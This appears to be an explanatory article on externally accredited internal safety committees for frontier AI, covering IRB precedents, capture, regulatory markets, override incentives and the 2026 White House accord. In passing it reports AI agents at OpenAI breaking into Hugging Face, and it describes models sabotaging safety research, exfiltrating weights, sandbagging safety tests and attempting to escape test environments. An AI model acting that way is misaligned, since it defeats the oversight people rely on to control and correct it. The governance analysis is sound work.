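# Externally Accredited Internal Safety Committees for AI Deployment Decisions

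## What an accredited internal safety committee is

An externally accredited internal safety committee is a proposed way of governing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Each company, or developer, keeps a standing committee that reviews decisions to train, use or release a model and can recommend or order a stop. An outside body, the accreditor, publishes a standard for these committees and inspects them against it. It accredits those that meet the standard and can later withdraw the accreditation. The idea comes from medical research, where American hospitals and universities have for decades run in-house committees that must approve a study on human subjects before it starts. Its appeal is that it combines company staff, who can see a new model long before outsiders do, with outsiders, who have less reason to please management.

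No AI company works under the full arrangement today. Under a voluntary White House accord, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and aim for a review by an independent board committee (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Their commitments do not include accreditation of the teams or committees.

### Who decides what, and who can see what

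The developer decides what to build and when. Following the model of the medical committees, it also picks the committee's members and pays for their work. Its management can in principle see everything, including training logs, test results, incident reports, and release plans.

The committee decides on particular proposals. Suppose an engineering team wants to let a new model write and run code inside the company's training systems. The team sends the committee its test results, a list of the permissions the model would have, and a plan for monitoring it. The committee can approve the proposal, ask for changes or refuse. If the committee can only recommend, management makes the final decision, and going ahead against the committee's finding, or without seeking one, is an override. Committee members see confidential material that no outsider sees, but it is mostly what the team submitted,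 unless they have the right to investigate themselves.

The accreditor makes no decisions about that model. Some months later, its inspectors read the minutes, interview the people involved, and check whether the proposal reached the committee, who voted on it and what management did next. They are judging how the committee and the company make decisions, so an accredited committee may well approve a model that turns out to be dangerous, and the accreditor may hear of it only afterwards. How much the inspectors should see of the models themselves is an open design choice, and an important one, because inspectors who read only minutes cannot tell a careful approval from a careless but well-documented one.

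### Three decisions, and why release is late

The committee mainly considers whether to continue a training run, use the model inside the company, or release it to the public. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let government intervene at much the same points. As a last resort, officials could go to court to halt development, internal deployment or external use.

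Internal deployment is the least familiar of these. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system is used for real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, found that in most cases the term "deploy" could cover more than public release. The word alone doesn't settle whether internal use counts, so a committee's charter would do better to name that use explicitly.

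A committee that reviews only releases reviews a model weeks or months after the developer starts using it internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. The company then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan to sell it generally. Some models may never go on sale, and a committee that reviews only releases would never review them.

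A lot can go wrong while a company uses a model internally before releasing it. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that run with fewer safeguards than public ones, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal model may read proprietary code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. Delaney and colleagues worry that a model, or an employee using one, could sabotage safety research, mount a cyberattack or copy the model's weights (the files of numbers that make it up) out of the company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, agents still in internal use at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that external assurance largely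 does not cover internal use before release.

METR, which evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a model could misbehave even during training, and that testing just before release does nothing to catch this.

Training and internal use are hard to review because neither has a launch date. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can keep fine-tuning an internal system and connecting it to others without producing fixed versions. A committee would therefore need review triggers that people other than the engineers can check, such as a set amount of computing power, a score on a test of dangerous abilities, or a new permission for the model. Otherwise, the engineers would decide when to inform the committee.

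### Four ideas close to it

With an accredited committee, approval of a model stays inside the company, and the state need not take part unless a law makes accreditation compulsory. Under government licensing, officials approve the model instead. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a licensing system based on US drug and aircraft approval. An agency would verify a developer's application and issue a "model deployment card" that lists the conditions of use, and any other deployment would be illegal.

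Outside testing is narrower. A testing group probes one model and reports what it found, but has no say in whether the company proceeds. Audits can cover more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "auditing" for rigorous outside evaluation of a developer's systems and practices and checks on its safety and security claims, both based on deep access to non-public information. Such an audit could also cover the committee, and an accreditor would probably want one as evidence, but auditors report on decisions that other people have made.

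An ordinary board committee has power over management, but no outside body certifies that the directors on it are able to judge a model's dangers or free to act on their judgement. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the company's nonprofit board and can halt a release, has no accreditor either. A board may also rely on internal audit, a team employed by the company but independent of management, to check that controls work. This team informs the board but does not decide on releases.

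Ethics boards differ in how much power they have. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines one as any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. That includes both Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions on Facebook and Instagram content bind the company, and Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the leadership. Management can ignore an advisory board without breaking any rule, but to ignore an accredited committee it would have to do so on the record and risk losing the accreditation.

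### Two meanings of "accredited"

The certification industry applies the word "accredited" to certifiers, meaning firms that a higher body has found competent to certify others. This sense applies when Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another working auditor, calls for rules on who may do this work under the White House accord. Both writers have a commercial interest in the answer (Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance), but their point holds regardless, since an inspection that anyone may carry out is worth little.

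A full scheme might need both layers, with one body vouching for the inspectors and the inspectors vouching for the committee. Proposals for independent verification organisations, which are private inspectors licensed by a government, focus mostly on the first layer. The committees themselves would still need to be inspected, because an inspector's credentials don't show that any particular committee has ever been able to refuse a deployment.

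### The model: institutional review boards

Researchers at an American university who want to try a drug on volunteers must first get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that the university usually runs itself or pays for. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) traces the system to a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed the course of syphilis in a marginalised Black population for 40 years with no outside evaluation or safeguards. By September 2019 the government had 11,913 IRBs on its register.

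The main rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, apply to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. The institution must give the government a written assurance that it will comply, signed by an official with authority to bind the institution. The agency can limit how long the assurance lasts or attach conditions. No study that needs review may start until the institution has certified that its institutional review board (IRB) approved it.

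An IRB has at least five members. One must work mainly in science, one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review.

The committee can approve a study, require changes to it, refuse it, or suspend it once it is under way. Parallel rules in the Code of Federal Regulations give IRBs the same authority over research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. A refusal is binding because the institution's officials may not approve a study that the IRB has not approved, though they may block one that it has. Under the same rule at an AI developer, a chief executive could cancel a release that the committee had cleared but could not order one that it had refused.

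A single experienced reviewer can approve a low-risk study, but a refusal always requires a meeting of the committee, so approving a study takes less effort than refusing it. The minutes must record the votes for, against and abstaining, and summarize any disputed issue. Federal officials may inspect and copy the minutes, so someone outside the institution can find out how often the committee refuses.

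The IRB model fits AI badly in one respect. An AI safety committee would exist mainly to weigh harm to people other than research participants, but under the regulations, an IRB should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) classes IRB review as early but narrow because it takes place before the work begins and looks at harm to participants.

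Accreditation is voluntary and comes on top of all this. The main accreditor is the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP), a private body that relies on experienced people from the same field. It examines the whole programme around a university's IRB and will not accredit the IRB alone. Under the standards in AAHRPP (2024), the examination includes how the organisation handles allegations that someone broke the rules. The whole programme seems the right unit to accredit at AI companies too, since a committee can review only what the rest of the organisation sends it.

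The procedure starts with a self-assessment and a review of written policies, which the applicant may have to revise. A site visit follows, in person or remote, and usually lasts two to four days. AAHRPP requires access to all key staff and all relevant records, and it refuses to accredit an organisation it cannot examine thoroughly. The visitors choose whom to interview. They spoke to forty people over two days at the University of Georgia in December 2025, according to UGA's *Human Research Protection Program*. The applicant then gets a draft report and has 30 days to correct errors or describe what it has fixed. A council of experienced reviewers decides whether to accredit the applicant. A first accreditation lasts three years, and each renewal lasts five.

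Between visits, an accredited organisation files annual reports and must report bad news within 48 hours, such as a warning letter from a regulator, a lawsuit or critical press coverage. The council can put the organisation on probation, which removes its name from the public list, or revoke the accreditation at any time. Government bodies also submit to accreditation. The National Institutes of Health has held it for its own research programme since 2014, and its *Upcoming Visit of the Association for Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs* (2026) tells staff that ethics review must be independent of the organisation's other units.

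Two features of the scheme would cause problems if AI companies copied it unchanged. The accredited organisations pay the accreditor's fees, and the inspectors' findings are confidential. The public learns only that a programme is accredited and since when.

### Four relatives

Other fields have set up similar committees or delegations and divided the powers differently. Jordan argues that the biosafety committee is the best pattern for AI, because it sorts experiments by risk and refers the most dangerous ones to a national body.

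| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who certifies | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal care committee (US) | The institution | A federal office accepts a written assurance; AAALAC, a private body, accredits the animal care programme voluntarily | The committee |
| Biosafety committee (US) | The institution; at least two members must be outsiders | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) registers it | The committee, for experiments that need its approval; the NIH director too, for the riskiest |
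| Delegated certification in aviation (US) | The manufacturer, from its own staff, subject to the regulator's approval | The Federal Aviation Administration authorises the company's unit | Unit staff can withhold a finding; the regulator can refuse the certificate |
| Nuclear safety committee (Britain) | The site operator | The nuclear regulator approves its terms of reference | The operator or the regulator; the committee only advises |

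The last two rows differ most from the IRB. In delegated certification, company employees act on the regulator's behalf, as Boeing staff did when they made findings on the 737 MAX. A British nuclear safety committee cannot stop anything itself, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell the regulator and give reasons.

### Capture

Capture is the process by which a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. It can happen without bribery, because committee members draw their salaries from the company, depend on its engineers for information, and socialize with the people whose launches they would be delaying. The Alan Turing Institute's *Internal Review Boards*, a short guide to such committees in AI, lists among their weaknesses internal pressure to approve projects that bring in revenue and, separately, limited authority, which means the company can proceed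 despite the committee's objections.

These are different failures, and accreditation would have to deal with both. A standard on membership and voting rights might give a committee the power to refuse without making its members more willing to use it. The accreditor can also be captured, most obviously where the companies it inspects pay its fees and can switch to another accreditor. The evidence therefore needs to show whether outside certification makes an in-house committee both willing and able to refuse.

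## Arguments and models: why in-house review might work and how it could fail

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982), a criminology paper, argues in detail for supervising a company's own reviewers as an affordable way for governments to control corporate crime. Its scheme was designed with drug factories, coal mines and company accounts in mind, but it closely resembles an accredited safety committee and addresses what should happen when management overrules the reviewers.

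### Enforced self-regulation

Under the scheme, each company writes its own rules and submits them to a regulator, which approves them or sends them back as too weak. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. The company must also set up an internal compliance group that looks for violations and recommends discipline. Government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough, but they also make occasional spot checks of the workplace.

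If management rejects the group's directions, the compliance director must report this to the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime. The regulator can then concentrate its few prosecutors on companies that often overrule their own reviewers. Braithwaite expected most managers to give in well before that point, since a public fight would usually be worse for them than complying. He thought the duty to report might even give compliance directors too much power.

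Much of his case rests on what insiders can find out. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, on a visit the staff expected. A quality manager elsewhere slipped under-strength samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this. An AI developer's committee could run a similar check by giving the company's testers a deliberately unsafe model.

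The scheme would also allow faster responses to new hazards, because a rule written for one company sets no precedent for others. Willing companies could tighten their rules as soon as researchers found a hazard, while the regulator argued with the rest. The scheme would cost the regulator less too, since the companies would pay for most of the inspections.

The evidence for this was mostly interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies, many of whom spoke in confidence. Parts of the scheme already existed. American coal mine operators wrote their own roof-support plans for government approval, and after a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced one mine official to sixty days in prison for ignoring such a plan. But no industry had combined company-written rules enforced by the state and an internal enforcer supervised by the state. Braithwaite could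 show that the parts were workable, but he could not show that the whole scheme would reduce harm.

If an accreditor reads all of a committee's minutes, the committee might write them less frankly. Companies raised a similar objection to rules that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1978, which required drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality assurance units. They argued that if FDA officials could read a unit's reports, the unit would write them for the FDA and stop being frank with management. The FDA agreed not to request the reports routinely. To address this problem, Braithwaite proposed keeping routine reports private as long as the company follows its reviewers' advice, and informing the regulator of the dispute when it doesn't.

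Readers of his drafts worried most about the reviewers' independence, and he conceded that nobody could guarantee it. Managers who lose control over the reviewers' promotions can still cut their budget, refuse their travel or give them bad offices. He wanted compliance directors to report to the chief executive or a board committee, and other compliance staff, not product managers, to decide on their hiring and bonuses. He also suggested requiring companies to tell the regulator when they dismissed a compliance director, and why.

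Part of Braithwaite's answer transfers poorly to AI. In some drug companies only the president could overrule quality control, and had to do so in writing. Braithwaite thought few presidents would take the risk, because one batch of a drug matters little at that level compared with an injured customer. A new flagship model matters more to an AI company's chief executive, so sending the dispute to the top may put it in front of the person who most wants to go ahead. The compliance groups he described also mostly looked for breaches of written rules, whereas an AI committee will often have to judge a danger that no written rule covers yet.

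### Capture, and who writes the standard

Braithwaite's argument depends on a regulator that wants the compliance group to be tough. The economist George Stigler had already given reasons to doubt that regulators would want this. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Voters would reject many of these favours in a direct vote, he argued, but holding a vote on every issue would cost far too much.

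Apart from money, industries often most want the state to protect them from new competitors. A cash subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the benefit with existing ones. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were fighting competition from trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore threatened railways less, and where roads were better. These factors together explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

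For accreditation, the theory raises more concern about the standard than about any one committee. Large AI developers might welcome a standard that requires a big permanent staff and years of records, because they could afford it and a start-up could not. They would also have the most experts to offer whoever drafts it. The resulting standard could be expensive to meet without ever stopping a release.

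Stigler's theory has limits. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it has become the standard reference for the idea. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. The trucking result also shows rules that responded to several interests, including the public's interest in its roads, rather than an industry in full control of its regulator.

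### Regulatory markets and the lenient accreditor

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that private regulators compete for clients, and they developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government licenses several private regulators, and every AI developer must buy the services of one but can choose which and can switch. The government sets the outcomes regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will draw money and talent into new methods of oversight that governments couldn't develop themselves. State bills on independent verification organisations use a similar structure. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*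 (2025) notes that its own closely related scheme would cover that company.

Letting developers choose their regulator could also lead them to a lenient one. Suppose three accreditors offer to certify safety committees. Before signing, a developer informally asks each how it would treat a committee whose chair reports to the head of product. Two say they would refuse accreditation, so the developer signs with the third. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the two stricter accreditors have lost perhaps a fifth of the possible market. When the next client asks about a similar reporting line, they call it a matter for improvement instead of grounds for refusal. Standards can fall this way without bribery, while each accreditor believes it is being practical.

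Hadfield and Clark's answer is that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. This could work for car accidents, which happen often enough for the government to compare regulators' records. It works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose two accreditors have three clients each, and each client has a 1% chance of a disaster per year under the strict accreditor and a 2% chance under the lenient one. The chance of having had no disasters after ten years is 74% for the strict accreditor and 55% for the lenient one, so the government would have learned almost nothing about which of them to shut down.

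They acknowledge part of the difficulty in their example for frontier models. To license companies that test whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons, they would start with a panel of experts who judge whether a company's methods justify "high confidence" in the model's safety. That is sensible, but it replaces a measured outcome with a judgement, and the panel also needs protection from capture.

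The market for accreditors might also be too small for much competition. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, suggests that there may be many fewer regulators than AI companies. With so few frontier developers, that could mean one or two accreditors. If there were only one, developers couldn't shop around, but they would also have only one organisation to win over.

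*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists remedies aimed at the accreditor's staff and board: making staff sell their stakes in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from the board, and capping the share of staff who come from the industry. These remedies don't change who chooses and pays the accreditor. A more direct remedy is to assign accreditors at random and pay them from a common fund, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, India.

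### How the AI proposals divide power

Jordan proposed a local review committee modeled on the biosafety committee, with at least seven human members, one of them from outside the institution. The institution would give the government a formal assurance of compliance, and the committee would sort projects into four risk groups. The lowest group includes game software that predicts what a player will do. The highest is for systems that could do irreparable harm and for which countermeasures are far off. Projects in the upper groups and any deployment without a reliable way to correct the system or switch it off would also go to a federal committee.

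Her committee would judge only a project's risk of harm, not whether AI research is worthwhile in general. She listed capture by powerful interests and packed memberships among the known hazards of such bodies. The federal layer may be hard to sustain. The national biosafety committee she used as a model had held public hearings on risky projects, but in April 2019 the National Institutes of Health turned it into a forum for broader discussion of science, safety and ethics.

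*AI Behind Closed Doors* splits the review of a model between two bodies inside or close to the company. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff tests the model before the company uses it, applies access limits and writes a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board then makes the final decision and sets out which employees may use the model and for what. It could also review their use afterwards. The board's members would be independent experts appointed by the company or, once models are dangerous enough to concern national security, government officials. The proposal includes no accreditor. The paper concedes in a footnote that an outside board is only as strong as its protection against being disbanded or overruled, and cites what happened to OpenAI's earlier board.

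Other proposals would keep the same decision-makers but give directors better information. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* for internal audit, which would also give whistleblowers someone to contact. He warns that senior management can capture the audit team too, and that the team's value depends on its members' ability to recognise bad practices. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, he and two co-authors treat binding authority as one design choice alongside the board's membership, legal structure and resources.

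*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* distinguishes audits of the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's governance, which includes safety committees, release gates and controls on overrides. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and its results go out of date fastest. Auditing governance is cheap, and the findings stay current longer because committees change less often than models do.

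This is encouraging for accreditors, who would mainly look at governance. But the same paper cites a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a three-year accreditation, like a first one from AAHRPP, would span about ten releases. By the end, the tests the committee relied on might have become useless even if its charter had not changed.

| Proposal | Who reviews | Who has the last word | Who checks the reviewers |
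|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite | The company's compliance group | Management, within the law, but the regulator hears of overrides | Government inspectors |
| Jordan | A local committee | The local committee, with federal review of high-risk work | The agency that receives the institution's assurance |
| Ethics board | A board inside or outside the company | The board or management, depending on its charter | No fixed arrangement |
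| Internal audit, in Schuett | An audit team | Management and the directors | The directors, usually through their audit committee |
| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | An internal team, then a separate board | The separate board | No accreditor |

### Government approval as the alternative

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, which takes the final decision away from the company. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a system in which the company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. They take no position on whether this is the best system even for drugs.

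They argue that it works for drugs because several conditions hold. The regulator can identify the product, a particular molecule, and the firm responsible for it. The regulator also sees the trials on roughly the same schedule as the firm. Researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and know how to measure it. A company also can't easily develop and sell a medicine in secret.

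Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Carpenter and Ezell find that the product is hard to define, that nobody can put good probabilities on the harms, that risks may spread from one place to another, and that many different actors build and use a system. An in-house committee helps with some of this because it can follow a model through successive versions and see work that no agency knows about. But it has no better science for estimating unfamiliar dangers, and no power over outsiders who modify a model after its release.

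The FDA's veto also leads firms to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably requires more evidence of safety before a launch than they would on their own. An in-house committee may not have this effect, because it starts with the company's own threshold. If an accreditation standard covers only membership, voting and minutes, even a fully independent committee will apply the threshold that management set. The standard would also have to cover how much evidence of safety is enough.

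Regulatory approval and in-house review can also coexist, as they do in medicine, where an ethics committee must approve a trial and the regulator must later approve the drug. Carpenter and Ezell expect a mix of institutions to evolve and stress the need to experiment with policies and learn from them.

### When an override pays

Suppose that a committee refuses a release and management considers going ahead anyway. Let G be what the company gains by doing so, q the chance that the accreditor finds out, and L what the company loses if it does. The expected loss is q times L, so the override pays unless

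qL > G.

If going ahead is worth $300 million and the chance of detection is 0.1, L must exceed $3 billion. If the chance of detection is 0.5, L only has to exceed $600 million, and at 0.9, about $333 million.

A private accreditor could hardly impose a loss of $3 billion by itself. It can withdraw its accreditation but cannot fine anyone, and under a voluntary scheme withdrawal somewhat damages the company's reputation and perhaps loses it some cautious customers. If the law required accreditation to sell AI services, a company with annual sales of $30 billion would lose $3 billion in sales within about five weeks of withdrawal.

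The threat of suspension would still deter a company only if management believed the accreditor would carry it out. An accreditor that suspends a large developer loses a major client and cuts off every business that relies on the developer's models, so politicians would press it to relent. If management puts the chance of suspension at one in five, the threatened loss has to be $15 billion to deter as much as a certain loss of $3 billion. Smaller penalties that the accreditor would impose, such as a public notice of each override, may deter more than a huge one that it would not impose.

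It is probably easier to raise q, the chance of detection. Braithwaite's duty to report does this by making it a crime for the person who knows about the override to hide it. The penalty also falls on an individual who has no share in the $300 million. If the duty raised q from 0.1 to 0.8, the necessary loss would fall from $3 billion to $375 million. A legislature would have to create such a duty, since an accreditor can write one into a contract but cannot imprison anyone for breaking it.

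The state can also make L larger. Braithwaite mentions the law professor John Coffee's "equity fine", which a company pays by issuing new shares to a public fund. That might suit an AI developer with little spare cash and a very high valuation. For a company worth $300 billion, a $3 billion penalty would be 1% of its value. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company is also under pressure because it needs the regulator's goodwill for its next products as well as the current one. If every future AI model had to pass through an accredited committee, an override today could slow releases for years.

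A stricter standard can reduce compliance. Braithwaite cites work by Viscusi and Zeckhauser showing that as a standard tightens, the cost of complying rises steeply while the expected penalty stays about the same. More firms then risk the penalty, and at some point overall performance gets worse. In the terms used here, a committee that refuses more valuable releases raises G, so an accreditor that demands tougher committees without increasing q or L should expect more overrides.

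The model also assumes that someone at the company weighs the expected penalty against the profit. Braithwaite describes the case of Allied Chemical, which earned $600,000 a year from a pesticide called Kepone and ended up paying almost $30 million after discharging it unlawfully into the James River. A detection chance of just over 2% should have been enough to outweigh one year's profit and deter the company. But the chief executive didn't know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. An internal group that had to report the violation to top management would have helped, even with the same penalty.

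### Shared blind spots

Deterrence does not stop a committee from approving a dangerous model in good faith. The usual protection is a second review, which is less useful the more often the two committees make the same mistakes.

Let m be the share of dangerous cases that each committee misses. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. The chance that both miss a dangerous case is

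P = m² + r·m(1−m).

The term m² is the chance that both committees miss a problem by coincidence. The rest is the covariance of their errors, which comes from shared blind spots. If each committee misses 20% of problems and their errors are independent, both miss 4%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The correlation reduces the share of the first committee's misses that the second catches from 80% to 40%.

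The correlation is likely to be high in AI. Both committees may read the same test results, produced by the same engineers, and few people outside the industry have the expertise to sit on either. In the arrangement that *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes, the board bases its decision on the team's report, which is likely to omit whatever the team overlooked. The board may consult outside experts, which would help if it did so routinely and not only when it already had doubts. The paper also discusses models that deliberately underperform on safety tests. A model that passed the tests this way would fool every committee that relied on them, so r would be close to 1 in such cases.

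Giving committees different information can therefore help as much as appointing better reviewers. Halving the correlation in the example from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the joint miss rate from 12% to 8%. If the correlation stayed at 0.5, each committee would have to cut its own miss rate from 20% to about 14% to get the same result. An accreditor could check whether the second committee runs its own tests, which is easier than assessing its members' judgement.

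These figures assume that either committee can stop the release alone. If management has to stop only when both object, a dangerous case goes ahead whenever at least one committee misses it. That happens in 36% of dangerous cases if the committees' errors are independent and 28% if they correlate at 0.5, both worse than the 20% for a single committee with a veto. However, two vetoes also block more safe releases. If each committee wrongly refuses 10% of safe releases, and these errors are independent, together they block 19%, which gives management more reason to look for a way around them.

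### Which assumptions evidence can test

Evidence from other fields can test several of the assumptions behind these arguments. Researchers can change who picks and pays an auditor and see whether the reports become more honest. They can compare accredited and unaccredited institutions to see whether accreditation goes with better conduct, although better institutions may be the ones that apply. Committee records show how often reviewers refuse, and researchers can survey reviewers about whether they felt free to refuse. An accreditor's history shows whether it has ever withdrawn accreditation from a client it depended on, which is better evidence about L than its rulebook.

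Researchers can also measure the miss rate and the correlation by giving two committees the same set of planted proposals with known faults. If each committee missed the faults in 20 out of 100 proposals, and 12 of those proposals were the same, the correlation would be 0.5. The test covers only faults its designers thought of, so a committee could do well on it and still miss a danger that is new to everyone.

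## What laws, accords and company frameworks now require

Whether a company gains from overriding its safety committee depends on who would find out and what they could do about it. For AI developers, both depend on a White House accord, a European code, a few state laws and companies' own safety policies. The accord calls for a committee most directly, but a company that never sets one up faces no penalty. The laws carry penalties, but they mostly let each company decide who reviews its models.

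### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. The document is two pages long, including the signature page.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

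1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
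4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The second layer is close to internal audit, and the fourth is an ordinary board committee with a specific job. Neither amounts to an internal safety committee, because nothing in the four layers gives anyone the authority to decide whether to train, use or release a model. Suppose the external auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses one in five of a model's attempts to escape its test environment. The board committee would have to ensure that the monitoring improves, but the company would decide whether to delay the next model until it does.

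The auditor also has a narrower job than an accreditor. The auditor assesses the controls and reports to the board committee, but nobody examines the committee itself. A committee that met once a year and accepted every management explanation would still fit the description.

There is no penalty for ignoring these commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced enforcement mechanism, and the phrase "morally binding" was Trump's. Trump did name the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. They could help after a crime, but failing to set up a board committee is not a crime.

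The accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", quoted in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The same report notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, and that some experts objected to the vague wording. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after that year's hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate.

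### The deadlines

On 3 December 2026, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is softer, as companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

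It is a little odd that the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. The standards are internal, so each company apparently writes its own. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee could therefore hold its January meeting without an audit report, and the company would still have met every deadline.

Still, the dates make the accord easier to check. Before December, a company that had done nothing could say it was working on it, but from January journalists and officials can ask each of the six for its auditor's name. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, which Semafor also calls nonbinding. Both descriptions seem right.

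The government's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could become the outside checker. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last company deadline. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, and another task force member is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

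The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but no new laws or rules were discussed at its first official meeting. For now the task force can embarrass a company and probably make its dealings with government unpleasant. That matters to the override calculation, but nobody can say how much.

### An industry body to write the standards

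The companies also agreed in the accord to meet regularly to set standards. Three of them had already begun planning a permanent organisation for this, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms.

The idea of an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called for one in July 2026. He expected industry to provide most of its money, since it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. That month the administration was considering a similar independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order to create one, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* indicates that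 it went no further.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead without the government, planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remain unsettled. The administration may yet give it some standing. Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation under the accord, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

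Certifying auditors would supply only one of the two layers of a full scheme, the vetting of inspectors. The body would be an obvious choice to add a standard for safety committees later.

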